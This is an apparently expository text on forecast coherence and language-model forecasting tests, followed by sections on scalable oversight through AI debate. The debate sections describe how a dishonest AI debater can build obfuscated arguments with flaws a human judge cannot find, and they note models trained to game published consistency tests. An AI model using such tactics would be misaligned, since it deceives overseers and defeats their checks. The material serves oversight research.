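In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the survey's question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The survey often gave different versions of a question to different random groups, so the contradiction is between average answers. Researchers who answered only one of the two questions did not contradict themselves.

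Averaging can't have created the gap. Each researcher gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. If every researcher thought that occupations would come no later than tasks, the average curves would show the same order, apart from chance differences between the groups. But the curves may have exaggerated the gap, because half of the researchers gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and 2116 is well beyond the last date they considered.

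Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That difference could explain a gap of 69 years only if the researchers surveyed thought such a disruption fairly likely. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations or, despite the instructions, estimated when employers would adopt the machines.

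The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Support theory predicts that this would make the date later, because it brings to mind specific occupations that might not have been automated yet. Researchers who answered about tasks had no such list. A future survey could test this explanation by asking half of its respondents to name the hardest tasks before giving a date.

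Other differences in wording also had large effects. On the question about tasks, researchers asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave a 50% chance within 34 years, but those asked for dates at fixed probabilities gave a 50% chance within 17 years.

A later panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with wording. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains that the institute had reported 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. Comparing this predicted share with someone else's probability could produce a contradiction where none exists.

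### The multiple-stage fallacy

Dividing a forecast into parts can also make it worse. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each one a 50% chance, which made the chance of winning about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%, but Silver's figures implied only 25%.

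The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to argue against multiplying long lists of probabilities. He gives three reasons why the answer tends to be too low:

- People estimate each later stage as things look now, when they should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded.
- They leave out other routes to the same result.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more stages can make anything look unlikely.

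Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's nomination doesn't prove that Silver was wrong. An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he looked, and that his chance of passing each stage was 95% if so and 45% otherwise. His chance of passing any one stage, taken alone, would still be 50%. But he would pass all six about 8% of the time. After he had passed four, his chance of passing the last two would be 68%, because his success would suggest that he was the stronger candidate.

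The third mistake grows with the number of stages. If six stages each have a 90% chance of success, all six will succeed 53% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who says 80% for each will estimate 26%. With twelve stages, the figures are 28% and 7%.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive someone whose body had been frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier stages had gone well, and that he saw no other route to success worth counting. He conceded that his first version had given too much probability to unspecified "other" failures, and agreed that it's hard to imagine properly how different the world would look after several surprising successes.

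He still defends the method because companies routinely use it to predict how many potential customers will complete a series of steps, and he says it works much better than guessing the final figure. This is weaker support than it looks, because a company can measure the success rate at each step on thousands of customers, while a forecaster has to guess the rates for a single election.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded and there is only one route to the outcome. If the answer is too low, the probabilities or the list of routes must be wrong, so the remedy is to improve those. For example, before estimating the chance that a fifth stage succeeds, a forecaster could ask what would probably explain four successes in a row.

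It also helps to estimate the whole directly and compare that estimate with the one built from the parts. Direct estimates have the opposite weakness, since a detailed story can seem more likely than it is, as it did to the forecasters who considered an invasion of Poland. When the two estimates disagree, a forecaster shouldn't automatically trust either one.

### Coherence and accuracy

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people who break the conjunction rule can't be expected to be well calibrated. For a well-calibrated person, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The argument is plausible, but the experiments compare people's probability judgments with each other, not with outcomes.

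The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a diplomatic crisis a 20% chance but an invasion followed by a crisis a 30% chance. These forecasts contradict each other, because the second outcome includes a crisis and so can't be more likely than a crisis alone. Changing both to 25% removes the contradiction and improves their Brier score whatever happens.

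| What happens | Score with 20% and 30% | Score with 25% for both |
|---|---|---|
| An invasion and a crisis | 0.565 | 0.5625 |
| A crisis without an invasion | 0.365 | 0.3125 |
| No crisis | 0.065 | 0.0625 |

The guaranteed improvement is tiny. A coherent forecaster who gave both events a 90% chance would score 0.81 if there were no crisis, far worse than the incoherent forecaster's 0.065. So an incoherent forecaster could always have scored better, but may still have outscored a coherent rival.

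Giving coherent people more weight when averaging forecasts will help only if they also tend to know more about the subject or judge it better. A simple test of coherence may just pick out people who have learned the rule that two things can't be more likely together than either one is alone. When graduate students with statistical training rated Linda's chances of being a bank teller and of being a feminist bank teller, 36% rated the second as more likely, compared with 82% of untrained students. But when the two statements were in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students with advanced training in statistics and decision theory made this error, almost as many as the 89% of untrained students. A test that uses coherence as a sign of good judgment should therefore keep related questions apart, so that forecasters can't pass just by spotting the connection.

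## Coherence tests of language-model forecasts

Suppose someone asks a language model whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of the world's banana exports by 2035. Nobody can grade the answer for years. But if the model gives 30%, then 45% when someone words the same question differently, at least one forecast must be wrong.

Old questions are a poor way to test models' long-range forecasting. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, explains in its post *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that a ten-year forecast can be checked today only if the question was asked ten years ago. Current models' training data covers those ten years, so the models would be reproducing the outcome instead of predicting it. Short-range questions avoid this problem, but it takes many of them to tell good forecasters apart.

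In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) compared forecasts with each other. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 groups of related questions and counted how often the answers strongly violated the rule that should connect them.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
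| Totals that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, don't shrink | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: (A given B) × B equals (B given A) × A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't comparable, because each rule has its own scale. The probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to more than 20 points above or below 100% to count as a strong violation, but the two sides of Bayes' rule had to differ by only four points.

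Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule and Bayes' rule did not fall. They rose slightly, though each rise amounts to only about five groups of questions and could be chance.

### Ten checks on one scale

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten checks and scored them all in the same unit. They built the tests in four steps:

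1. **Collect questions.** They took 242 from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write 2,621 more from news articles. They used 1,000 of the news questions to measure accuracy. All the outcomes were known, but came after the models' training data ended.
2. **Combine them.** GPT-4o turned the questions into logically related sets, such as P, Q and "both P and Q". A model also rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid pairing SpaceX's value with Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
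3. **Verify the sets.** Another request to a model rejected sets that didn't have the intended relationship.
4. **Ask each question separately.** Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each check.

If a flawed set slips through the third step, a forecaster could fail without contradicting itself.

The scoring uses a Dutch book, but instead of trading at fixed prices, the forecaster changes each price as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from *old* to *new* gains ln(*new* ÷ *old*) if the event happens, and ln((1 − *new*) ÷ (1 − *old*)) if it doesn't. A negative result is a loss. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the score is

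−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor does best by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which earns about 0.01 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count any set of forecasts that scores 0.01 or more as a failure.

The sum of the forecasts 0.89 and 0.01 is also 10 points away from 100%, but they score about 0.057. At fixed prices, a bettor would make 5 cents per ticket in both cases. The changing prices give more weight to errors near 0 or 1, which is sensible because a 1% chance and an 11% chance can call for very different decisions.

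Contradictions were common by this standard. On the questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of those on rewording.

### Whether the scores predict accuracy

Because the outcomes were known, Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate.

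| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" is between the Fréchet bound and the less likely of the two | 0.68 | 0.54 |
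| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P × (Q given P) × (R given P and Q) equals "P, Q and R" | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals its average given Q and given "not Q", weighted by how likely each is | 0.20 | −0.11 |
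| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These figures are rough because they compare only 14 forecasters on the site questions and 12 on the news questions, and some of those are the same model with a different prompt. Even if all 14 were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The best of the ten checks is also likely to have done well partly by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the two conditional checks, because they did well on both sets of questions.

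A correlation could also appear simply because better models are better at everything. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. (A second measure, which compares each contradiction with the random error expected from a careful forecaster, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions about events up to the start of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and made 3,000 checks from them. GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks, but only 7% of the consequence checks. The accuracy of its forecasts can be measured by 2028, when the outcomes will be known.

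### Searching for every contradiction at once

Instead of checking one rule at a time, Andrews and Sarkar search for the best bets against all the forecasts together.

The researchers showed each model a share's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a particular range. They measured returns in units of the share's recent standard deviation and used four basic ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges and their combinations make 14 questions. Fifteen models answered all 14 questions, each question in a separate session, for 100 "stock-days" (a stock-day is one company on one date).

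The search chooses a stake for each event, positive for buying a ticket and negative for selling one. The profit for any given outcome is

the sum, over all events, of stake × (payout − stated probability),

where the payout is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The search maximises the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, while the sizes of the stakes add up to no more than 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly. It finds a guaranteed profit whenever the forecasts contradict each other in any way.

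In one case, a model gave these forecasts:

| Range of the return | Stated probability | Bettor's stake | Nearest coherent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 40.00% | Buys a third of a ticket | 41.1% |
| 0 to 1 | 38.33% | Buys a third of a ticket | 39.4% |
| −1 to 1 | 81.67% | Sells a third of a ticket | 80.6% |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the wide range's probability. The bettor buys the narrow ranges and sells the wide one. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor is certain to keep a third of the gap, or about 1.1 cents.

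The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. These ranges exaggerate the contrast. A perfectly coherent model would have a guaranteed profit of zero, so the ratio between two small profits can be very large. Even an excellent forecaster's Brier score would be far from zero, because nobody can predict the next day's share prices well.

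Coherence and accuracy ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence separated the models more clearly, with statistically significant differences for 101 of the 105 possible pairs, compared with only 32 for accuracy. Some models' training data ran past the test dates, which may have affected their Brier scores.

Questions about joint events made forecasts less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two shares at once, GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed losses rose by a further 0.24 cents per dollar. Adding questions cannot lower this measure of incoherence, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were connected. Forecasts were less coherent on the more closely connected sets, whether the events involved two shares or two days.

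### Separate chats and shared ones

The coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When the model answered all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. When it answered them separately, irrelevant remarks could make the incoherence much worse, including one from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five attempts, random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence.

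Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern with questions about politics, technology and other public events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the question groups for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4.

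These models can evidently apply the rules of probability when they are given related questions together, but they lack a consistent set of estimates to draw on when the questions are asked separately. A test in one chat therefore reveals little about how consistent the forecasts will be for someone who asks one question today and a related one next week, so the right test for that user puts each question in a separate chat.

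### Forecasts that are possible but absurd

FutureSearch found that the best forecasting agents rarely break logical rules outright. Unlike the models in the share-price test, its agents spend several minutes researching each question and read dozens of pages, so they may well do better.

But forecasts can obey every rule of probability and still be implausible together. In FutureSearch's example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent, since Austria is one such country and 7% is less than 8%. But they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that Austria will be among its targets. A sensible correction would lower the Austria forecast a lot and raise the broader one slightly.

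FutureSearch has a language model look for inconsistencies among the forecasts and revise them. It then measures how many percentage points the forecasts moved on average across all the questions. Smaller moves mean the original forecasts were more consistent with each other.

The company tested nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions from its own benchmark. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes the benchmark as a set of 1,907 questions that already have answers, with a frozen copy of the internet so that agents can't look up the answers. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, and its forecasts moved the least, by 0.96 points per question. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate, and its forecasts moved the most, by 2.04 points. The rank correlation across all nine was 0.85. The measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

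Several of the nine agents use the same underlying model, so they aren't nine independent cases. Opus 5 also has more recent training data than the others, though FutureSearch looked for signs that this data contained the answers and found none.

A bigger problem is that the measure depends on the reviewing model's judgment of what is plausible. A reviewer that forecasts well will tend to change accurate forecasts less, even if coherence has nothing to do with their accuracy. FutureSearch could test this by showing the reviewer each forecast without the related questions and checking whether the size of its revisions predicts accuracy equally well.

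FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes the repair step as part of the forecasting service it offers customers. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that its agent was ahead of 162 other bots in a Metaculus tournament. That ranking is good outside evidence that the whole system forecasts well, but it doesn't show how much the repair contributes.

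### Does repairing forecasts make them more accurate?

Repair improved the Brier scores of all nine FutureSearch agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031. Four of the gains were statistically significant. The agents with the least consistent forecasts usually gained the most.

Paleka and colleagues had concluded that repair doesn't reliably improve accuracy. For each question, their system generated one or more related questions, collected GPT-4o mini's forecasts for all of them, and worked out the prices a bettor would move them to. It then used the new price as its forecast for the original question. They repeated the process up to four times, with these results on the news questions:

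| Check enforced | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Repairing the forecasts made them worse with some checks and better with others. Enforcing the negation check also made the forecasts far more consistent on that check, but roughly doubled the size of the violations on the conditional check.

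The negation result looks impossible at first, because there is a proof that repair must help. Dragonevskiy, extending an earlier theorem by Predd and colleagues, shows that moving a set of incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set always reduces its total squared error. Whatever happens,

new total error ≤ old total error − (distance moved)².

However, the guarantee covers only the total for the set, and Paleka and colleagues kept one forecast from each set. If a forecaster gives an event 80% and its opposite 40%, the nearest coherent forecasts are 70% and 30%.

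| What happens | Squared error on the event | Squared error on its opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.04 → 0.09 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.64 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.49 | 1.00 → 0.98 |

The total falls by 0.02 whether or not the event happens, but if it does happen, the forecast for the event itself gets worse. If such events happen more than 75% of the time, someone who keeps only that forecast will lose accuracy on average.

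Repairing a forecast using the model's answer to the negated question in effect averages two estimates of the same probability. If GPT-4o mini is worse at negated questions, which are often awkward to read, averaging in its answers to them would make its forecasts less accurate. Two wordings of the same question are more likely to produce equally good estimates, so averaging them removes some random error. This would explain the table, but the pattern doesn't always hold. When Dragonevskiy repaired a small model's answers to factual questions, the share of correct answers rose by 8.5 points for negations and fell by about three points for paraphrases.

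FutureSearch's repair differs in two ways that make a gain more likely. The related questions all come from the benchmark, so the score includes every forecast that changes. The reviewer also uses knowledge of the world, such as how unlikely Russia is to invade Austria, which can't be derived from the rules of probability. Because the repair doesn't simply move the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain, and some of any gain may come from the reviewer's knowledge rather than coherence.

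The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A minimal repair lowers the total error of a set of contradictory forecasts, but improving one particular forecast requires knowing which of the conflicting answers to trust more.

### Coherence without knowledge

Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question requires no knowledge, but a forecaster that did so would pass seven of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues. It would fail only the "but" check and the two conditional checks. For example, if P and "Q given P" are both 50%, then "P and Q" should be 25%, but the forecaster would answer 50%. The conditional checks also best predicted accuracy, so a tester who can run only a few checks should probably start with them.

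This forecaster would also fail the share-price test. It would give each of the four basic ranges a 50% chance, for a total of 200%. A bettor could then make 25 cents per dollar staked, which is a worse result than any of the 15 models had.

Coherence tests cannot catch a dogmatist who is certain of one consistent story. FutureSearch replies that this matters little for good agents. If each forecast is reasonable by itself, the set can be coherent and wrong only if the errors all point in the same direction, which the company thinks takes effort. But one mistaken assumption could easily cause such errors. An agent that wrongly expects a war to end soon might be too optimistic about trade, refugees and energy prices, and those forecasts would be highly consistent with one another. A reviewer that shared the assumption might even change the one correct forecast to match the others.

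Developers can also train a model to pass a published test. Dragonevskiy trained a small model to give consistent answers, and its contradictions on negated statements almost disappeared. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers no longer tracked the truth. Failed training sometimes produced answers of about 50% to everything, and sometimes produced confident answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

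Adding a reward for accuracy on statements known to be true or false largely solved this problem. Eight of ten runs then stayed stable, and the models got slightly more facts right on average than models trained on facts alone. But with a larger model, one run in four still collapsed. The method also requires known answers, which distant forecasts don't have, so a developer would have to use short-range questions and hope the benefit carried over to longer-range ones.

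Paleka and colleagues suggest that testers keep some checks secret, or have a second model write new ones that it predicts the forecaster will fail. New checks take little effort to produce because their system writes the questions automatically. They make it harder for a model to pass by learning the test, but a dogmatist would still pass every one.

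## Oversight that judges a claim by its subclaims

Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, which works only if people can tell which answers are good. A reviewer may be unable to judge a change of several thousand lines to a program but able to check whether one function in it returns the right value. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to combine such small judgments into a trustworthy verdict on the whole.

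Splitting a claim into subclaims helps only if the subclaims are easier to judge than the claim itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it an open question whether they are in AI safety research. One subclaim there might be about how relevant a certain experiment is, and experts may well disagree about that too.

### Recursive debate

In recursive debate, two AI models argue in front of a human judge:

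1. The first model gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The second model picks a subclaim that it thinks is false.
3. The first model splits that subclaim into smaller ones, and the second picks again.
4. When a subclaim is small enough for the judge to check, the judge's verdict on it settles the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The second model objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version works differently. The judge then only has to look up how that version behaves.

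If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes three levels deep, the full argument has 1,000 pieces at the bottom, and the judge looks at one. That piece is good evidence about the whole only if the second model can pick out the piece most likely to be wrong. If it can, and the piece it picks is sound, the rest of the argument probably is too.

The first model could instead write out the whole argument in steps a person can check, so that its opponent can search for the mistake. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach an answer quickly by methods people can't follow, while an argument for the same answer in steps people can check would be far too long to write.

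### The physics debates and cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in place of the models. An honest debater defended the right answer to a physics problem, a dishonest one defended a wrong answer, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. The problems involved things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Many of the first judges, who were hired online, were careless, so the researchers added a screening test. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the debate problems were too hard for them.

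The researchers kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found new ways to win. When debaters gave evasive answers, the researchers made them state explicit claims. Some then made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the fault lay in how the claims were joined. To catch this, the researchers also let debaters dispute, in any round, which answer to the main question was better given the subclaims.

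Debaters also used ambiguous words and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The researchers used cross-examination to counter this. With AI debaters, the organisers would save a copy of a model whenever it made a statement. The opponent could later question that copy, which wouldn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute. A debater that hadn't settled on a meaning would risk contradicting itself, and the opponent could show the contradiction to the judge. Since people can't be copied, the researchers instead used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

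Cross-examination tests coherence, much like asking a forecaster related questions in separate chats. It has the same weakness, because a debater with a consistent false story can pass.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even under the improved rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that nobody, including the debater, could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

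A simple version starts with a false claim, such as that a weak bridge will hold a heavy lorry, and a coin under a cup that nobody has looked at. The debater defending the claim makes two subclaims that together imply it: the coin landed heads, and if it landed heads, the bridge will hold. If the coin landed heads, the second subclaim is false, and if it landed tails, the first is. The honest debater knows that one of them is false but can't tell which. Splitting both subclaims the same way gives four, again with exactly one false, and after eight rounds there are 256.

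No judge would accept an argument about coins, so debaters need subclaims that sound relevant. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily.

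The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and the sound arguments in these debates also depended on many steps. Two of them had around 30 subclaims each with less than half of the argument written out. On the smallest subclaims, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a subclaim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

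An experienced physicist might sense that the dishonest argument takes an odd route, but that sense comes from solving many problems and is hard to justify to someone who hasn't. The judge also can't reject an argument just because it differs from the debater's real reasons, since honest debaters too have to replace their intuitions with explicit steps.

This evidence consists of worked examples, with no success rates. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an argument for every physics problem they had studied, but according to a reply under their post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

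### One false subclaim in 300

Suppose an argument depends on all 300 of its subclaims, and exactly one is false. If nobody knows which one, each subclaim deserves 99.7% confidence, yet the conclusion can be certainly false. The small doubts add up to 100%, as they do for the million lottery tickets that are each almost certain to lose. So approving each subclaim separately is not enough to establish the conclusion.

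If one of an argument's 300 subclaims is flawed, a judge who checks 30 at random has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, finding no flaw in 30 checks would raise the chance that it was sound from 50% to only about 53%. A 90% chance of finding the flaw requires 270 checks. Even checking all 300 may not be enough, because a judge who wrongly rejects one true subclaim in 100 would reject about three in a sound argument.

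Random checks work much better if the conclusion can survive some false subclaims. Suppose it would be wrong only if at least 30 of the 300 subclaims were false. Then if the conclusion is false, at least 30 subclaims must be false, and 30 random checks would find one or more of them about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore suggest trusting an argument only if it is short enough for such checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws.

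*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another remedy, testing whether a debater can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. For example, a debater might claim to know that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of a long list of ranges. Its opponent could multiply two primes it had chosen and ask a fresh copy of the debater the same questions about the new number. Since the opponent knows the answers, it could expose a bluff. But the copy might recognise the planted question, and for some kinds of problem there is no practical way to create an example with a known answer.

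### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In their version, called prover-estimator debate, the first model is the prover and the second is the estimator.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
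4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge checks in each round whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability it gave to the claim they support. The prover gains points from the estimator if they are off in the direction the prover named, and loses points to the estimator if they are off in the other direction. In the last round, the comparison is with the human verdict. The stakes grow every round, so a prover that catches the estimator late can make up for all its earlier losses.

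The argument with 300 subclaims shows why this helps. The estimator can give every subclaim 99.7% and the conclusion 0%, which is coherent because it also holds that exactly one subclaim is false. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 99.7% is too low. If a person then judges that subclaim, the prover's reward is 1 or 0, for true or false, minus the estimate. On average this comes to

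(299/300 × 1/300) − (1/300 × 299/300) = 0.

The prover usually gains a tiny amount and occasionally loses nearly everything, so on average it doesn't benefit from the false argument. Under the older rules, an opponent guessing at random would have found the false subclaim only once in 300 debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- **Completeness.** If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument, it can secure a known minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does.
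- **Soundness.** For any prover, there is an estimator, needing not much more computing power, that limits the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This holds even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated.

A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly can therefore be limited to about 80% of the reward an honest prover can earn, so training that rewards winning should favour honesty.

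These results hold on average, so any single debate may still reward the wrong side. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in one split, so a real debate would have to arrange the 300 subclaims as a tree of small splits. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it the way the proof does requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. Irving adds, in the comments on the post, that the two models need similar knowledge. A much stronger prover might hide flaws that the estimator couldn't anticipate.

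### Stability, and the correction of 2026

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can cause only a limited error in the probability of its conclusion. An honest prover needs a stable argument. Suppose all 300 subclaims are true, but a dishonest estimator gives probabilities as if exactly one were false. It again gives each subclaim 99.7% and the conclusion 0%. It is completely wrong about the conclusion, but the prover can gain very little by challenging any one subclaim, because each estimate is only a third of a percentage point too low.

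The first version of the proof measured errors in conditional probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. In the example, the overall probability of the last subclaim is 99.7%, close to the true 100%, but its probability given that the other 299 are true is 0%. Under the old definition, that 0% would have counted as a huge error rather than one of the small errors that a stable argument has to withstand.

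The corrected paper also measures stability with a number, ρ. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than some amount, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ times that amount. For an argument with 300 true subclaims, ρ is 300 divided by the number that would have to be false to overturn the conclusion.

| False subclaims needed to overturn the conclusion | ρ | Largest error in the conclusion if each subclaim is off by a third of a point |
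|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 points |
| 30 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 150 | 2 | 0.7 points |

This is the same slack that protected Adams and Levine's conclusion about the telephone survey.

The number of false subclaims needed to overturn a claim affects how many debates training takes. If each claim is split into ten subclaims, over three levels, an opponent who picks branches at random hits a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. The corrected protocol needs on the order of ρ³ debates to produce a useful signal. That is about eight if it takes five false subclaims to overturn each claim, but 1,000 if one is enough, so the protocol has no advantage over random checking for an argument that needs every step.

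Many sound arguments are like that, including most mathematical proofs. Barnes, commenting on the first version, objected that its definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, and said that the protocol didn't solve the examples from the physics debates. A judge can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting sound ones, and the new protocol makes only limited progress on that problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the new protocol may fail on some questions even when both models know the answer. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

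Outside mathematics, a prover may be able to make its argument more stable by offering several independent lines of evidence and requiring only most of them to hold. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better this way. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Five studies that all used the same faulty instrument would seem to make the argument more stable when they don't.

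### Training models to debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with a stronger model as the final judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving estimates close to 50% even though it had access to the passage.

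Guan and Hou argue that the rewards in the theory don't translate into something models can learn by ordinary training, and that the small scale of their experiment wasn't the only problem. The experiment can't establish that, because its largest model had only eight billion parameters and trained for 120 rounds. Results from models that can't split a claim sensibly are weak evidence about models that can. The experiment also didn't include any deliberately obfuscated arguments.

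Stronger models have done better in a simpler kind of debate, where a critic attacks an answer without splitting it into subclaims. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and a weaker model judged them. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy, because some wrong solutions were very convincing. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the first model reply raised accuracy further on programming problems but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. In the main experiments, which covered only 28 problems, critics often named several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge was likely to doubt them.

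### Accuracy on the parts and on the whole

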